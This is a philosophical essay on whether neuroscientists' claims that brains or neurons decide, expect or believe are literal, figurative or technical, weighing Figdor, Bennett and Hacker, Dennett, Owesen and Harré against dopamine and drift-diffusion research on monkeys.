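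Churchland's wording varies within one essay. Her title ascribes knowledge to neurons, but her opening sentence is "My knowing anything depends on my neurons", which Bennett and Hacker could accept. Later she writes of a "decision to modify synapses" that can be global or local. She means that a chemical signal may spread widely or act on particular synapses, and she could have left out "decision" without losing anything. She also writes that the bee's neuron registers a reward as worse than expected, and here "expected" is harder to replace. The neuron's response depends on what the bee has found in earlier flowers, and any substitute would have to describe the same relation between past rewards and the present one.

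Later experiments supported part of the 1997 account and complicated the rest. When Steinberg and colleagues (2013) artificially activated dopamine neurons in rats at the moment of reward, the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have learned little about, so the firing helps cause learning. Dabney and colleagues (2020) found that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how large a reward must be before they fire more than usual, and proposed that the neurons together represent a range of possible rewards rather than the single average in the original equation. Jeong and colleagues (2022) argued that dopamine release in mice better fits a different model, in which a reward prompts the animal to learn what preceded it and may have caused it.

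If Jeong and colleagues are right, dopamine neurons may not signal errors in predicted reward. That would not refute literalism, which allows such claims to be false. But it would weaken Figdor's evidence that neurons can predict, which is largely that this model fits the data.

### From the same equation to the same activity

Even a perfect fit might not show that "expects" is literally true, because a thermometer follows roughly the same rule and we wouldn't say that it expects a temperature. When V(next) is 0, the learning rule moves V by a fixed fraction of the difference between the reward and V. Each second, the reading of a thermometer in a bath moves by roughly a fixed fraction of the difference between the water's temperature and the reading. If someone kept moving the thermometer quickly between a hot bath and a cold one, its reading would settle near the average, just as the monkey's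 value settles near 0.5.

Drayson (2020) gives a similar example in *Why I am not a Literalist*: fluid equations can predict the movement of cars, because density and rate of flow are related in traffic much as they are in liquids, but nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. She also points out that the equations were never evidence that water is a liquid, because scientists already knew that and built the model on it. Similarly, psychologists assumed that people decide and then modelled how they do it. If the model's fit to people didn't show that people decide, it is unclear how its fit to flies could show that flies do.

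Figdor (2020) replied to Drayson and two other critics in *Why literalism is still the best game in town*, and concluded that their criticisms had left Literalism stronger. She had already argued in her book that a model's symbols stand for the same things in the new domain, partly because the scientists who extend the model intend them to. Drayson answers that a modeller's intention isn't generally enough to make a model represent something. Drayson is right, since wages don't become predators when an economist intends the symbol for them to mean "predator".

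Figdor could give a better reply. In her 2014 paper, she argued that verbs for activities extend to new subjects in ways that nouns for objects don't. Traffic flows even though it isn't a liquid, and "flow" may well be literal here. But her own example of the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey shows that this doesn't always work. Preying is also an activity, yet economists who fit the equations to wages and jobs haven't shown that either preys on the other. The equations describe how two quantities rise and fall together, which is most of what matters about flowing but only a small part of preying.

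The temporal difference equation describes the mismatch between what the learner expected and what came, and how that mismatch changes later expectations. That is a large part of what we mean when we say that a dog expects its dinner, but it leaves out the dog's wanting the dinner and waiting by the bowl. A monkey can want and wait in this way, but a thermometer can't. A dopamine neuron is an intermediate case, because its firing affects what the monkey will later want and do, but the neuron itself doesn't want juice or wait for it.

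Figdor's argument also doesn't account for a difference between flies and neurons. Smortchkova calls the step from humans to other organisms horizontal and the step from humans to their parts vertical. Scientists who apply a model of choice to a fly are applying it to another animal, but when they apply the temporal difference model to a monkey's dopamine neurons, they are still studying the monkey's learning. The equation fits both the learning and the firing because the firing is part of how the monkey learns, which gives us no reason to add a second subject with expectations of its own. Besides, the firing corresponds to δ, the error, and not to V, the expectation. The model therefore supports saying that the neuron signals an error in a prediction much more strongly than it supports saying that the neuron predicts.

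In *The Mental States of Persons and their Brains* (2015), Tim Crane argues that scientists aren't confused when they say that the brain represents the world, and he explains what they might mean using the idea of a scientific model. One could treat inference similarly. A scientist who says that the brain infers depth from shading would be describing a process in the brain using a model in which premises lead to a conclusion. The description could be accurate in the respects that matter even if the brain contains nothing like a premise. This would rebut the charge of nonsense without relying on Figdor's claim that "infers" refers to the same activity in brains and in people.

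Drayson also objects that other models of decision-making don't fit flies. Psychologists sometimes describe deciding as a series of steps, in which someone frames a problem, sets a goal, recalls the options, picks a rule and applies it. Flies lack the reasoning skills for this. Neuroscientists describe activity in a particular part of the parietal cortex, a brain structure that flies don't have. Figdor grants that if the choice model fitted a body of water, scientists would have good reasons to deny that the water decides, and Drayson thinks they have similar reasons to deny that flies do.

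Figdor could answer that the other models take an unrealistically complicated human thinker as the standard. Drayson replies that the model with steps is abstract enough to apply to a machine, and that psychologists developed the choice model by studying people too. Her reply defeats the general charge of bias. Still, Drayson's evidence that flies don't decide is weaker than her evidence that water doesn't. People often choose between two pictures in under a second without recalling a list of options, and flies' lack of a parietal cortex doesn't show that they can't decide, just as their lack of a human eye doesn't show that they can't see.

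Smortchkova suggests that because the models psychologists apply to people are already highly abstract, "decision" in the laboratory may not mean quite what it means in ordinary life. Extending the word to neurons would then take it from one non-literal use to another. Figdor insists that any account of psychological states, even a behaviourist one, must apply to humans and nonhumans alike. That would give the word the same meaning for the student in the experiment and the fly, but it wouldn't show that either of them decides in the ordinary sense, as a judge does.

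### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, objects that Figdor assumes what she needs to show. He imagines a world in which people live among automata that look and behave exactly like them, until every human being but one has died. The survivor infers that everyone around him has a mind because this is the simplest explanation of their behaviour, and he is wrong. García Rodríguez concludes that simplicity can help us work out what a creature with a mind is thinking but can't establish that it has one. Likewise, we may learn from a shared model which steps a fly goes through in deciding, provided that flies decide at all.

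He finds this assumption in Figdor's own descriptions of the research. She writes that the fruit fly study "did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions". She also writes that scientists developed the temporal difference model for phenomena to which the psychological concepts "already applied, if for qualitative reasons". If so, the mathematical evidence depends on the likenesses to human beings that it was supposed to improve on.

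According to García Rodríguez's *Reply to Figdor* (2020), Figdor replied that the argument about other minds plays only a supporting role. Figdor's main support for Literalism is the scientific practice of extending models. Figdor adds that scientists can't be blamed for assuming that flies are doing something cognitive, because extending a model consists in making that assumption. García Rodríguez answers that he isn't blaming the scientists. He says they can assume that flies decide while studying how flies do it, but a philosopher asking whether "decide" properly applies to flies can't make the same assumption.

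He is right about that, but his story of the automata would also stop us from concluding that our neighbours have minds. A form of reasoning can be good even if it fails in some imaginable world. A more modest version of his objection does work against the claim about neurons. The rival explanation in that case is that the monkey expects the juice and the neurons carry out part of the process. This explanation isn't far-fetched, and it is at least as simple as Figdor's.

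García Rodríguez also suggests a form of Literalism he finds more plausible, the No-Core view. On this view, no single feature makes something cognitive. Members of the category share various features from an open list, which includes flexible behaviour, a fit with mathematical models, conscious feeling, and links to beliefs and desires. People have all of these, while neurons, on his reading of Figdor, have only the first two. Neurons would still belong to the category as atypical members, just as a cucumber is a fruit although people don't usually eat it for dessert.

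Figdor accepted that this is compatible with Literalism and denied believing in essences, but she wondered whether it would leave neurons with only watered-down versions of human capacities. García Rodríguez replied that an atypical fruit isn't a lesser fruit. A bigger problem is that his account seems too permissive. If having some feature from the list is enough, and fitting a mathematical model is on the list, it is hard to see how he could exclude the thermometer. His own example also counts against him. Botanists classify cucumbers as fruit because they develop from the ovary of a flower, not because they share one or another feature with apples, and developing from the ovary is the sort of core feature he wants to do without.

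### How much a concept can lose

Crelier (2022), in *Attributing Psychological Predicates to Non-human Animals*, accepts a moderate Literalism about animals but doubts that it applies to bacteria or neurons. One of his examples is an experiment on regret. Rats spent an hour a day going round a series of feeding zones, each with a different food, where a sound signalled how long the wait would be. The experimenters knew which foods each rat liked and how long it was prepared to wait for them. When a rat skipped a good offer and then got a bad one in the next zone, it would pause and look back, and the activity in two areas of its brain was more consistent with the food it had missed than with the food in front of it. Rats that got a bad offer without having made a mistake tended to look ahead to the next zone. The researchers could therefore distinguish regret from disappointment.

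Crelier thinks it makes sense to speak of regret here because we can also say that the rat prefers some foods, remembers the last zone and knows what it is waiting for. We can attribute one such state only if we can attribute many related ones, and this requires a rich enough pattern of behaviour. He argues that bacteria lack such a pattern, even if the same mathematics describes them and people. The same seems true of a dopamine neuron. It fires less when the juice fails to arrive, much as a disappointed animal might slow down, but it doesn't prefer or remember anything else.

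In her book, Figdor tries to avoid this requirement by limiting it to what a creature believes or wants, not the attitudes of believing and wanting themselves. She adds that even if a mind needs a setting of norms, other organisms might have norms of their own. Crelier finds neither answer convincing. He thinks we wouldn't recognise a life with only one kind of attitude as mental, and that norms as rich as those of human language are very unlikely in cells.

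Crelier also argues that each psychological concept has some core features, and that if it loses them all we have a new concept under the old name. Figdor uses the temporal difference model to argue that surprise needn't involve any conscious feeling. Crelier accepts that a model may prompt such revisions, but he thinks that which features we can drop depends partly on whether we still recognise the concept. Figdor could reply that we recognise concepts by features familiar from human life, and she asks why those features should be essential. The question is fair, but it helps her more with some verbs than with others. A neuron that "prefers" inputs at a certain frequency responds most strongly to them. It has no options to choose between and nothing it would rather have, so very little of the concept of preferring is left. Much more of the concept of signalling an error is left when VUMmx1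 responds to an empty flower.

Figdor's later work offers a different test of whether two abilities are the same. Figdor (2022), in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, distinguishes cognitive characters from cognitive phenotypes. In biology, a character is a trait that stays the same trait through descent while its form changes, as the forelimb does in bats and whales. Figdor uses this idea in *Individuating Cognitive Characters* to classify abilities such as depth vision in the praying mantis and signalling between plant cells. If common ancestry decides whether two abilities are the same, a thermometer doesn't have an ability just because it fits the right equation. But ancestry connects the traits of one organism with those of another, and it is much less clear how ancestry could show that a neuron has an ability of the animal it belongs to. Ancestry also couldn't settle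 anything about artificial systems, though Figdor's earlier work had left open whether Literalism extends to them. Figdor (2024), in *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, treats the idea of cognition that came out of artificial intelligence as a separate scheme from the human and evolutionary ones, and leaves open how the three will be related.

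## Readings between literal truth and nonsense

Figdor thinks "the brain decides" can be true, while Bennett and Hacker think it makes no sense. Both views assume that scientists who write it mean "brain" and "decides" literally, but that assumption could be wrong for either word. "Decides" may name a weaker capacity than the human one, or something scientists have defined for their own purposes. "Brain" may stand for the person. The sentence may also be a loose way of saying what the brain is for.

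### Parts with simpler capacities

Someone who plays chess against a computer usually predicts its moves by assuming that it wants to win, has noticed the threat to its queen, and will act sensibly given its goals and beliefs. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, and it requires no knowledge of the computer's circuits. He contrasts it with the design stance, in which we predict what a thing will do from what it and its parts are for. For example, someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven because it is designed to, and doesn't need to credit it with beliefs or goals.

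Dennett thinks that the beliefs we attribute in this way are more than useful fictions. Balderas Rosas (2014) explains in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* that people who believe that astronauts landed on the moon may share no particular brain state. Their behaviour still follows a pattern, which we can find only by attributing that belief to them. She compares such patterns to the rules of aerodynamics, which are present in the shape of a bird's wing although nobody put them there.

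In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett placed people and their sensations at one level of explanation and brains at another, which he called sub-personal. Hornsby (2000) notes that Dennett didn't claim complete originality, since he found the distinction implicit in Gilbert Ryle and Wittgenstein. By 2007, in his reply to Bennett and Hacker, he was also defending the use of psychological words at the sub-personal level. He called it "an empirical fact, and a surprising one" that parts of our brains do things strikingly like guessing and deciding (quoted in the Better Movement blog post *Does The Brain Think?*).

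Dennett agreed that attributing full belief to a part of the brain would be a fallacy, but he thought that a part could have "an attenuated sort of belief" (quoted in Crane, 2015, *The Mental States of Persons and their Brains*). A small girl can sort of believe that her father is a doctor without fully understanding what doctors are. Dennett argued that part of a brain can likewise sort of believe that a door ahead is open.

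Bennett and Hacker reply that the child meets some of the usual criteria for believing this, because she says that he is a doctor and points to his office when asked where the doctor is, whereas no part of a brain can do either. They also argue that a person who believes that a door is open has a reason to walk through it, and ask whether a part of the brain that sort of believes this has a reason too, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

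Their question has an answer if the theorist says more than "sort of". Suppose a circuit becomes active when there is an opening ahead and steers the legs towards it. We then know what to expect from the circuit and what would count as a malfunction. It is less clear that the circuit has even a faint belief about a door. What someone believes about a thing depends on how they think of it. Oedipus believes that he has married Jocasta but not that he has married his mother, although Jocasta is his mother. We could find out whether a child takes something to be a door or just a gap in the wall by asking her or seeing whether she looks for a handle. If the circuit responds identically to doors and gaps, nothing about it would settle whether it believes there is a door ahead or just a gap.

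Dennett might say this is one of the connotations he has removed, since he lists comprehension among them. But without comprehension, little is left of believing. "Decide" may lose less, because a part of a brain could at least have several possible outputs and settle on one.

Crane supports Dennett by pointing out that words often spread to new cases without becoming ambiguous. The answer to "Can people fly?" is no if a child is asking about Superman, but it may well be yes if someone is asking about travel to Turin, and "fly" hasn't acquired a second meaning in the strict sense. Crane believes "thinks" may have spread to brains in the same way. Nothing in how language works rules this out, which is a good answer to the charge of nonsense. But we accept that passengers fly because they travel through the air, which is most of what flying is. Someone who extends "decides" to part of a brain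 has to identify something it really does that makes up just as much of deciding.

### From a chess player to a switch

Dennett attributes simple capacities to parts mainly because doing so helps explain the capacities of the whole. To avoid a regress of inner deciders, he uses the traditional method of dividing the person into less capable agents, then dividing those, until a machine could do the work of each.

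For example, a chess player can choose between two moves by working out the position each leads to, scoring each position, and playing the move with the higher score. Suppose one move would leave her six points ahead, counting a pawn as one point, a knight as three and so on, and the other would leave her five points ahead. We can divide the player into an agent that finds the resulting positions, one that counts the points, and one that compares the totals. The agent that compares the totals doesn't need to know anything about chess, because it just receives two numbers and reports which is larger.

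In binary notation, which uses only the digits 1 and 0, six is 110 and five is 101. We can compare them digit by digit, starting at the left. The first digits are both 1, so we move to the second digits. These are 1 and 0, so the first number is larger and we can stop. An agent that compares a single pair of digits in this way doesn't need to know what a number is. Its output must be on when the first number's digit is 1 and the second number's digit is 0, and off otherwise.

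Two switches in a row can detect when one wire is on and another is off. A current on the first wire closes one switch, and a current on the second opens the other, so electricity gets through only in that case. A similar arrangement can detect that two digits match and pass the comparison on to the next pair. At this level no part seems to choose or compare, and nobody would think a switch needs an agent inside it.

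Engineers can build a simple chess program this way, but it doesn't follow that people choose moves like this. Neurons don't store scores as rows of binary digits, and a strong player may reject most moves without scoring them. The example shows only that one can explain how a system chooses without leaving a smaller chooser inside it unexplained.

Balderas Rosas asks whether this kind of explanation is legitimate and sets out two dilemmas for it. One is about predication, which here means applying a word to a subject. Theorists who apply psychological words to parts of the brain seem to commit the mereological fallacy, but if they refuse to do so, they can't take the intentional stance towards the brain.

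Her other, ontological dilemma concerns what kinds of thing exist. At some point, the explanation replaces psychological words with mechanical ones. If the two sets of words describe different kinds of thing, the theorist has been relying on dualism without admitting it. If the theorist avoids this by never making the replacement, the explanation is empty, because "the comparer decides" still contains the word that needed explaining.

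She answers the ontological dilemma by denying that there are two kinds of thing. "She chose the safer move" describes how a whole person behaves in a game, while "the output is on" describes the job of one part. Dennett made this harder to see in 1969, when he called pains non-mechanical and brain processes mechanical. Dänzer, in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, similarly argues that the distinction applies primarily to descriptive statements, not to the things they describe. This seems right. When we go from the player to the switches, we stop describing the player, but nothing mental disappears.

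Balderas Rosas agrees with Bennett and Hacker that a brain can't display the behaviour that shows what a person believes. But she argues that Dennett can still avoid the fallacy, because he uses psychological words in a technical or nearly technical way. Calling a part of the brain a decider is a revisable guess about its function, or a label for a job that nobody has analysed yet. Researchers can discard the label once they understand what the part does.

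This keeps the method but gives up much of what Dennett wanted to say about the parts. In the chess example, "reports the larger number" is all the description of the comparer we need. Adding that the comparer sort of decides would explain nothing more. The regress ends because we stop using psychological words, and it would end the same way if those words had never been true of the parts.

A system's parts may also do simpler things than the whole without doing the same thing more weakly. Houses consist of bricks, but a brick isn't a weak sort of house. A program can choose a move by finding positions, counting points and comparing totals, but it doesn't follow that any of these steps is a modest case of choosing. A description of the whole may also have no counterpart in the parts. Dennett's own example is a chess program whose designer remarked that it thinks it should get its queen out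 early. The program had no rule about this. The habit came from many other rules working together, so no part sort of thought the queen should come out early.

Bennett and Hacker's complaint about renaming is justified when theorists apply a psychological label and explain no further. They say that we learn nothing from hearing that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to form lasting memories of events, sort of remembers for a short while. The label can still suggest what to investigate, and Dennett claims that such labels have led to useful hypotheses and experiments. Bennett and Hacker answer that no well-confirmed theory in neuroscience has come from his explanations. Balderas Rosas leaves this dispute to neuroscientists, whose judgement wouldn't settle whether the labels are true. Dennett admits that enthusiasm for intentional language sometimes misleads researchers,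 citing Stephen Kosslyn's work on mental imagery.

The decomposition works less well for "interpret". The comparer's numbers count as scores only because they stand for the strength of positions, and in a chess program the designer made sure that they would. Dennett wrote in 1978 that something is a representation "only for or to someone" outside the representing system. He could say that evolution and learning do for a brain what the designer does for the program, which might explain how a brain state comes to have the function of indicating depth or danger. But an explanation of how a dark patch can mean danger to somebody would still have to include something about the animal that runs away.

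### Decisions and estimates without minds

Figdor treats Dennett's attenuated capacities as one version of the technical view, on which "decides" has a new scientific meaning. She understandably considers this view her strongest rival, since its supporters can accept almost everything she says about scientific practice. They can agree that the scientists aren't speaking figuratively, that their sentences can be true, and that new evidence is changing how they use the words. They disagree with her only about whether the old and new uses refer to the same activity.

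Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar before psychologists applied it to people, contains a good example of a technical sense. Suppose a listener must say whether a faint tone was present in some noise. The theory assumes that each trial produces a reading, x. In this example, the readings spread around 0 when there is only noise and around 2 when there is a tone, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Because the two spreads overlap, no rule can be right every time. A simple rule is to answer "yes" whenever x is above a cut-off, c.

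If c is 1, the rule gives "yes" on about 84 per cent of the trials with a tone and about 16 per cent of those without. Lowering c to 0.5 raises these figures to about 93 and 31 per cent, so the listener misses fewer tones but gives more false alarms. In this theory, a decision is the response that the rule assigns to a reading. The definition does not require anyone to deliberate or to know that there is a rule. A smoke alarm makes a decision in this sense whenever it compares the amount of smoke with its setting.

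Statisticians define an estimator in a similar spirit. It is a rule that assigns a number to any set of data that might turn up, where the number serves as a value for some unknown quantity. They judge the rule by its error over many sets of data:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the rule is off on average, and variance is how much its results scatter. Suppose a bathroom scale reads 2 kilograms too heavy on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. Its mean squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. Averaging four independent readings cuts the variance to a quarter and the mean squared error to 4.25, but leaves the bias unchanged. The definition of an estimator is broad enough to include a rule that answers "70 kilograms" for everyone who steps on the scale, although that is usually a bad estimator of their weight.

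Figdor argues that anyone who says these words have separated from their everyday meanings must explain where the line falls without assuming that human capacities are the real ones. Some people give "decides" a purely behavioural meaning for a fly and a richer one for a person, but she finds no good reason for treating the two differently. Others, including Dennett, treat the fly's capacity as a weaker version of ours. Their view requires three scales to match: from the full meaning of a word to thinner ones, from full capacities to weak ones, and from complex things to simple ones. Figdor asks why the human end of each scale should set the standard, since we don't regard a mantis shrimp's vision as an inferior copy of human vision.

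Her objection has force against both of these versions, but not against the definition in signal detection theory, which doesn't separate people from other things. Under that definition, the listener and the smoke alarm make decisions in exactly the same sense. The difference is between two meanings of the word, and both can apply to the listener, who may also decide, in the ordinary sense, to go home early. So a technical sense can exist without being a lesser version of another sense or having been devised to set humans apart from flies.

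Technical meanings sometimes replace everyday ones as science advances, as happened with "gold", and Figdor could reply that the same will happen with "decide". But a word can also keep both meanings. In physics, work is force multiplied by the distance something moves in the direction of the force, so a porter who stands holding a suitcase does no work on it. In the everyday sense he is still working. "Work" has kept both meanings because physicists need a quantity for their equations and other people need a word for labour. "Decide" could easily keep both meanings too, because courts and families will still need a word for something that people can be held responsible for.

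It is misleading to establish a result using one sense of a word and report it using another. Suppose researchers find a circuit whose output changes when its input passes a certain level, and they call this change a decision. People can reasonably blame a decision-maker for being hasty, but concluding that they could blame the circuit for being hasty changes the meaning of "decision" partway through the argument. The mistake is obvious here, but it is harder to notice when people read in a headline that the brain decides before its owner does and conclude that they have no say in what they do.

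The reverse mistake makes a modest finding sound exciting. The University of Washington's news item describes a brain that "embraces truth" in a graded way, which is an attitude towards a claim. The study behind it found that firing varied with the monkey's certainty. An easy test is to replace the suspicious word with its definition and see whether the conclusion still follows. For example, "the alarm decided that there was a fire" becomes "the amount of smoke passed the setting", and it doesn't follow that the alarm made a judgement.

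Scientists could avoid the problem by inventing new words, as Noam Chomsky did when he wrote that people "cognize" the principles of grammar. Bennett and Hacker ridicule the term because someone who cognizes a principle can't state it, recognise it, teach it or forget it. They add sarcastically that cognizing is otherwise just like knowing. These differences are a reason not to treat cognizing as a kind of knowledge, but the new word is still useful because readers are unlikely to assume that it implies the ordinary features of knowing.

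### When "brain" stands for the person

Another reading keeps the everyday meaning of "decides" and takes "brain" figuratively. A driver who says that her new set of wheels was expensive may mean the whole car. In this kind of synecdoche, a word for a part stands for the whole. Owesen (2022), in *Does the Brain Think?*, proposes that "the brain decides" often works the same way and means that the person decides.

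He bases this on the evidence scientists offer. Frith asks readers to test his claim on a figure, then writes that "we" interpret the spots as concave or convex. Damasio's remark about brains follows a passage about how long "your decision" would take by calculation alone. Crick points out that you see depth in a photograph even though moving your head shows you that it is flat. At these points, all three describe what people do and see, and none cites a brain scan. Their evidence therefore supports saying that the person decides or interprets as much as it supports saying that the brain does.

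On this reading, the sentences of Crick, Damasio and Frith can all be true without any brain having a belief, so they would not be evidence that science has found minds in unexpected places. Owesen also explains why scientists would say "brain" and not "lung". We say "wheels" for a car because wheels matter to driving, and brains matter to thinking in a way that lungs don't.

Owesen is right about the evidence, but we can't always tell what a claim is about from the evidence for it. When a doctor sees that a patient's skin has turned yellow and says the liver is failing, the claim is about the liver, even though the doctor has seen the patient only from the outside. Frith could likewise be inferring what happens in people's brains from what they see. His remark that the rule is part of the brain's wiring suggests that he is.

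Owesen would answer that he isn't concerned with what Frith had in mind, because he claims only to describe what would make speakers' sentences true, not what they intend to communicate. This is awkward for a theory about a figure of speech. "Wheels" refers to a car because speakers use it that way and expect others to understand. If a scientist intends "brain" to refer to the brain, as the word normally does, it is hard to see what could make it refer to the person instead.

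Putting the person back into the sentences also gives mixed results. "People can often decide well in seconds" is a fair paraphrase of Damasio. But Crick's sentence becomes "what you see is what you believe is there", which is often false. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them and believes they are equal. Owesen allows for beliefs and decisions that people aren't aware of, so he could say that the viewer also has an unconscious belief that the lines differ. He gives a similar account of Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert's 2004 statement that the central nervous system "employs probabilistic models" in learning movements. On his reading, a tennis player may estimate the speed of the ball by such a model without knowing it.

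That reading is possible, but it implies that people have many beliefs and estimates they would deny having. Dennett instead takes Crick's sentence as a claim about how a part of the brain processes data from a visual pathway. His interpretation fits Crick's contrast between you and your brain, a contrast that disappears if "your brain" just means you.

In *Does the Brain Think?*, Owesen concludes that his reading is better than the charge of nonsense, because it is more charitable to a successful science, but he finds no compelling reason to prefer it to a literal reading. One possible reason is that if my brain literally thinks and so do I, there are two thinkers in my chair. Eric Olson has argued that I couldn't then know which of them I am, since my brain would also think that it was me. Owesen accepts Derek Parfit's solution, that "I" could refer to the human being even in a thought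 the brain is having.

Owesen also assumes that we are human beings and not brains. Gillett (2022) reports in *Brains, Neuroscience, and Animalism* that some scientists now claim that each of us is identical to a thinking brain. If they are right, Owesen's figure of speech would be reversed, and "the human being thinks" would be a figurative way of saying that the brain thinks.

Owesen himself further limits this reading to cases where the grounds for saying that the brain decides are also grounds for saying that the person does. These grounds need not be behavioural. If a scan shows that a completely paralysed patient is answering questions in her head, the scan is evidence about the patient, and a doctor who says "her brain understands us" may mean that the patient does. But recordings from neurons often support a claim about the neurons without supporting a matching claim about the animal.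 When Hubel and Wiesel wrote that a cell preferred a slit at a certain angle, they had measured the cell's firing but had no evidence that the cat preferred such slits, so "the cell" can't have stood for the cat.

Owesen says that no one in the philosophical debate has documented a sentence about the brain that falls outside his account. Gazzaniga's claim that the brain knows our decisions before we do seems to fall outside it, though Owesen could again appeal to unconscious knowledge. Even if that works, Owesen's account doesn't address most of Figdor's examples from the journals, which are about neurons rather than brains.

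### Organs as tools

Rom Harré offered another way to connect the person with the brain in a lecture published in 2012. He agreed with the whole-animal view that brains and their parts don't think, imagine or suffer in the sense that people do. But he argued that it makes sense to call the hippocampus an organ for remembering. The gardener does the digging, not the spade, but we can't say what a spade is without mentioning digging. Harré held that we also identify many parts of the body by the tasks people use them for, and that some of those tasks are psychological.

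This allows neuroscientists to say that the hippocampus is for remembering while the person does the remembering. It also puts everyday psychology before neuroscience, because researchers could find an organ for remembering only because they already knew what it is for a person to remember. Harré therefore denied that neuroscience is the core of psychology, although he thought the two could combine in a hybrid science.

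The case of Henry Molaison shows both the strength of this account and what it leaves out. In 1953 a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain, along with some surrounding tissue. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation and recall much of his early life, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. This is strong evidence that people need the hippocampus for one kind of remembering. But it gives no reason to say that the hippocampus did the remembering by itself, just as a gardener's inability to dig without a spade gives no reason to say that the spade did the digging by itself.

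The comparison with tools is weaker than the claim about organs. A gardener chooses a spade and can put it down, whereas most people have never heard of the hippocampus and couldn't choose to stop using it. Eyes are closer to tools, since we can direct them and cover them. Bennett and Hacker accept that we see with our eyes, but they say we are no more conscious with our brains than we walk with them. Harré believed he could answer objections to calling the brain a tool. He may not have needed to, because an organ can be for something just because of what it contributes to the animal's life. The stomach is an organ for digesting, although nobody uses it the way a gardener uses a spade.

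On this account, if monkeys need part of the parietal cortex in order to decide, that part is an organ for deciding, although the monkey does the deciding. The account is less helpful with single cells and synapses. A rivet helps hold a spade together but isn't a tool for digging, and a single synapse may be related to remembering in a similar way. Showing that a synapse is for estimating would require evidence of what that synapse itself contributes, not just evidence that the whole animal makes estimates.

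## Do neurons that accumulate evidence decide?

Whether a monkey needs part of its parietal cortex to decide is an empirical question, and neuroscientists have tried to answer it by silencing the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). Many cells in this area are active when a monkey plans an eye movement. They are among the strongest candidates for neurons that decide, because in one well-studied task their firing builds up while the monkey is making up its mind and reaches about the same level each time just before it answers.

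### The moving dots

The monkey looks at the centre of a screen with a target on either side. A patch of dots appears. Some move together towards one target and the rest jump about at random. The monkey reports which way the dots are moving by looking at the target on that side, and gets a drink if it is right. Experimenters make the task harder by having fewer dots move together. When none do, there is no right answer, and the experimenters reward the monkey half the time.

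*The Neural Basis of Decision Making* (Gold and Shadlen, 2007) reviews a version of the task in which the monkey may answer whenever it is ready. Experimenters recorded from 54 LIP neurons, each of which responds to targets in one part of the visual field, and placed one of the two targets in that part. The neuron's firing then rose if the monkey was going to choose that target and fell if it was going to choose the other. When the monkey chose that target, the average rate climbed by about 89 spikes per second each second if the motion was strongest, and by about 21 if there was no net motion. But about 50 milliseconds before the eyes moved, the rate was close to 69 spikes per second however strong the motion had been.

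Gold and Shadlen take this common level to mean that the decision ends when the neurons for the chosen target reach a critical rate of firing. In an experiment with four targets, the firing started lower but again reached a common level by the end. With two targets, if the monkey chooses the other one, a different group of neurons determines when the decision ends. A neuron whose target is on the left can fire more or less strongly, but other neurons fire for the target on the right. So if anything in LIP chooses between left and right, it has to be a population that includes both groups.

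### A running total with two limits

Gold and Shadlen explain the underlying idea with two coins that look alike. One is fair, and the other is a trick coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Someone picks one at random and tosses it until she is ready to say which it is. She keeps a running total, in which positive numbers favour the trick coin. Each head adds 0.182, the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.5, and each tail subtracts 0.223, because the logarithm of 0.4/0.5 is −0.223. If she is content to be wrong about 5 per cent of the time, she can stop when the total reaches 2.94 or −2.94, since 2.94 is the logarithm of 95/5. Seventeen heads in a row would be enough for her to answer "trick", and fourteen tails in a row for "fair".

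Evidence about moving dots arrives more or less continuously, and the corresponding model is the drift-diffusion model:

dx = v dt + s dW

Here x is the running total, which starts at 0. In each short interval dt it changes by v dt on average, where v, the drift, is larger for stronger motion. The term s dW adds random noise of strength s. The process stops when x reaches either +A or −A. If v is positive, +A is the correct answer and −A is an error. Two results follow:

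probability of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vA/s²))

mean decision time = (A/v) tanh(vA/s²)

*Optimal Decisions* (Holmes, 2005) gives equivalent formulas in different symbols. If v, A and s all equal 1, the choice is correct 88 per cent of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. The second figure follows from the first. The process ends at +1 on 88 per cent of trials and at −1 on the other 12 per cent, so its average end point is 0.76. Since x drifts by 1 per unit of time, the average trial must last 0.76 units.

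Doubling the drift raises accuracy to 98 per cent and cuts the mean time to 0.48, which matches the finding that monkeys are faster and more accurate when the motion is strong. Doubling A instead gives the same accuracy but raises the mean time to 1.93. The limits therefore control how much speed the decision-maker gives up for accuracy. To predict a whole reaction time, modellers add the time the subject spends taking in the stimulus and preparing a response, which Figdor describes as non-decision time.

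The model is popular partly because it is efficient. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, by Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, analysed six models of choices between two options and showed that all but one can be reduced to it. The paper describes it as the statistically optimal procedure, meaning the most accurate for a given speed and the fastest for a given accuracy.

These equations can describe a monkey, a population of cells or a computer program. For the monkey, modellers work out v and A from its choices and reaction times, without measuring x. In LIP, x corresponds to the balance of firing between the neurons for one target and those for the other. In a program, x is a number in memory that changes by a small random amount at each step until it passes a limit. Such a program could be ten lines long, and it would get 88 per cent of its answers right with no dots as input.

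A good fit to choices may not even show what process produced them, although the argument from shared models treats it as strong evidence that all three decide. O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* that models of this family can make similar predictions about behaviour although their mechanisms are fundamentally different. That is a good reason to record from neurons. But if the fit leaves the mechanism open, it can hardly settle whether whatever has that mechanism decides.

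### What would make the neurons the decider?

Gold and Shadlen define a decision as deliberation that ends in a commitment, and compare it to the work of a judge or jury. In their comparison, the running total corresponds to the deliberations, and the limit corresponds to the rule that determines when the jury has a verdict. Even if LIP cells carry the running total exactly, that doesn't make them the decision-maker, because the total corresponds to the jury's deliberations and not to the jury.

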